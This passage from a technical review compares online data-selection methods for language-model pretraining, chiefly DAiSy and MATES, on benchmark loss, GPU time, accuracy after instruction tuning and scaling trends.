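Most of the comparisons so far give each method the same number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget would rather know which method gives the best model for the same total time on the same machines. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2023), which Fan and Jaggi cite, found that the gains from choosing data during training largely vanish for Transformer language models once the time spent choosing is counted. (Transformers are the type of network used for nearly all large language models.)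 Fan and Jaggi therefore compared DAiSy with other methods both at equal numbers of tokens and at equal total time.

The table gives a 124-million-parameter model's loss on five target benchmarks after 33.6 billion training tokens, and the GPU time for the whole run.

| Selection | Window factor | Benchmark loss | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 3.521 | 28.8 |
| DSIR | 4 | 3.452 | 34.7 |
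| MATES | 5 | 3.435 | 66.5 to 76.8 |
| Embedding similarity | 4 | 3.321 | 32.8 |
| DAiSy | 4 | 3.299 | 33.7 |
| Embedding similarity | 64 | 3.129 | 43.5 |
| DAiSy | 64 | 3.040 | 43.4 |

With the same number of training tokens, MATES lowers the benchmark loss by 0.086. The loss on general web text stays at 2.887 with MATES, but DAiSy raises it by 0.114 even with a window factor of 4. Despite the lower benchmark loss, average accuracy over the eight test tasks was almost the same with MATES (44.1%) as with random selection (44.0%).

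With equal GPU time, MATES does worse than random selection. The random run finished after 28.8 GPU-hours with a loss of 3.519. In the same time, MATES reached 3.573 and OPUS reached 3.625. For MATES, 17.9 of those hours went to selection.

The comparison puts both methods at some disadvantage. These runs follow a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate until step 256,000, and models usually improve noticeably as it falls. Random selection had completed the schedule. Judging by the timings, MATES had done about 97,000 steps, with the learning rate still at roughly 70% of its peak, and had just used compute on a third round of selection but hardly begun to train on the selected data. A MATES run planned from the start to finish in 28.8 GPU-hours might have closed some or all of the 0.054 gap.

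The result still agrees with *No Train No Gain* for a model this small. It doesn't contradict the comparison by Yu and colleagues, which also counts the FLOPs used for selection, because selection takes a much smaller share of total FLOPs for their larger models.

DAiSy needs far fewer tokens and much less computation than random selection to reach a low loss on the target benchmarks. With a window factor of 4, it matched random selection's final loss using 7.6 times fewer tokens at 124 million parameters and 4.7 times fewer at 720 million. Its steps take 17% longer for the smaller model, so the saving there works out to about 6.5 times less GPU time. Even if a single run had to embed every candidate document, DAiSy would need only about a quarter of the computation that random selection uses. These speed-ups apply to the loss DAiSy was built to lower, while its loss on general web text remained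 higher than random selection's.

Fan and Jaggi trained each model with only one random seed because more runs would have taken too much computation. They believe the gains are too large to be due to the seed, which is reasonable for DAiSy. Their control runs, which targeted ordinary web text, ended with benchmark losses 0.03 to 0.05 higher than random selection. This gives some idea of how much runs can differ when selection has little effect. DAiSy's reductions of 0.22 to 0.48 are far larger than that difference, while MATES's reduction of 0.086 is larger by much less.

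### How much does a simple static method achieve?

The similarity baseline compares each document with the average embedding of the reference data. It uses the same embeddings and candidate windows as DAiSy, but no gradients or information about the model, so comparing the two methods comes close to isolating the benefit of adapting data selection to the model.

When the reference data are benchmark questions, DAiSy's advantage over similarity is modest. Selecting data by similarity achieves 82% to 92% of DAiSy's reduction in benchmark loss across the two model sizes and three window factors. In average accuracy over the eight tasks, DAiSy leads by 1.7 points at 124 million parameters with a window factor of 64 and by 1.6 points at 720 million. Much of that lead comes from LAMBADA, which was not a target. Both methods lose accuracy on it at this setting, but similarity loses more.

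Selecting data with the influence model helps more when the reference data are highly graded educational pages. With a window factor of 64, selecting by similarity achieves only 55% of DAiSy's reduction in benchmark loss for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. This is likely because an average embedding describes a set of similar science questions quite well but a varied collection of web pages poorly.

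A stronger static competitor is to train on FineWeb-Edu itself.

| Training text | Average accuracy, 124M | Average accuracy, 720M |
|---|---|---|
| Random FineWeb | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 45.8% | 52.2% |
| DAiSy, educational target, window 4 | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| DAiSy, educational target, window 64 | 47.4% | 53.2% |

These averages are calculated from the eight task scores. The filter alone gives about half of DAiSy's best gain for the smaller model and three quarters for the larger. DAiSy beats the filter only with a wide window, and does slightly worse than the filter with a window factor of 4. In the multilingual experiment, training on randomly selected pages with high grades gave a benchmark loss of 3.274, nearly as low as DAiSy's 3.244, and a higher Global-MMLU score than DAiSy's.

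DAiSy therefore adds about 1 to 1.5 points of accuracy to what a good static filter achieves, at least on these benchmarks. That is much less than the 3 to 5 points separating its best runs from random FineWeb. The difference matters for judging the whole field, because few developers now train on web text without a quality filter.

### Do the gains survive instruction tuning?

Most people use language models that have been further trained to follow instructions, so a gain from pretraining would matter little if that training erased it. To test whether the gain lasts, Fan and Jaggi fine-tuned their 720-million-parameter models on Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers, for one to five passes over the data. They then measured accuracy on seven reasoning tasks, with questions given either as plain text or in the chat format used for tuning.

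The table gives the best average that each model reached in the five passes. DAiSy and similarity used educational pages as reference data. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

| Pretraining text | Plain text | Chat format | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random FineWeb | 49.0% | 46.6% | 35.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.0% | 50.4% | 34.9% |
| Similarity, window 64 | 50.5% | 49.3% | 38.1% |
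| DAiSy, window 4 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 36.8% |
| DAiSy, window 16 | 51.9% | 50.8% | 37.3% |
| DAiSy, window 64 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 36.8% |

DAiSy models keep a clear lead over random selection after tuning. In the chat format, every DAiSy model was 2.0 to 4.8 points ahead after every pass. With plain text, the lead for a window factor of 16 fell from 5.0 points before tuning to 3.9 after five passes.

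The lead over FineWeb-Edu is much weaker. In the chat format, DAiSy is ahead by 0.4 points with a window factor of 16 and 0.8 with 64, but FineWeb-Edu does best on plain text. Tuning lowered every model's accuracy on plain questions, but by very different amounts. On ARC-Easy, for example, the DAiSy model with the narrowest window dropped from 63.7% to 43.4%, below the model trained on random text. With changes this erratic and only one run each, small differences between methods are impossible to interpret.

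Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, bear little relation to the reasoning scores. All the models improved steadily with more tuning, and Fan and Jaggi conclude that instruction following develops independently of reasoning accuracy. The choice of pretraining text seems to affect what a model can answer more than how well it learns to follow instructions.

This experiment didn't include MATES. Its gains in pretraining are much smaller than DAiSy's, so it would take several runs of each kind to find out whether they remain after tuning.

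### Evidence at larger scale

The largest models in these experiments are small by current standards. MATES was tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters, DAiSy on up to 720 million and Group-MATES on up to 3 billion. BLISS was tested on up to 2.8 billion, but with text chosen for a smaller model. Wang and colleagues used OPUS on an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, after its normal pretraining. They continued training it on science text and report better results from 0.5 billion selected tokens than from the full 3 billion. This is encouraging for adapting a finished model to a specialised subject, which is a much shorter and narrower task than pretraining from scratch.

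For methods tested at two model sizes, the gain over random selection usually shrinks as the model grows. MATES's gain falls from 1.3 to 1.1 points on C4 and from 0.9 to 0.8 on DCLM. Group-MATES's gain falls from 2.2 to 1.2 points, and DAiSy's largest reduction in benchmark loss falls from 0.480 to 0.399. BLISS is an exception, with its gain rising from 1.4 to 1.5 points. The trend is too slight, and the runs too few, to predict the gain for models 100 times larger. The larger models also trained on about the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, so they were at an earlier stage of development when training stopped.

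Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how well MATES would work with many billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. They see reasons for optimism, since larger runs have more text to choose from and more to gain from efficiency, and selection would use a small share of the compute. But they expect large runs to have stability problems that small experiments don't reveal. MATES changes the training text every few thousand steps, which might add to these problems, and a single failed run can waste far more compute than selection would save.

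None of these papers reports pretraining a production-scale model from scratch with its method. Group-MATES was partly developed at Meta and OPUS at Alibaba's Qwen team. This shows that large developers are interested in online selection, but it isn't evidence that either company used it to train a released model.
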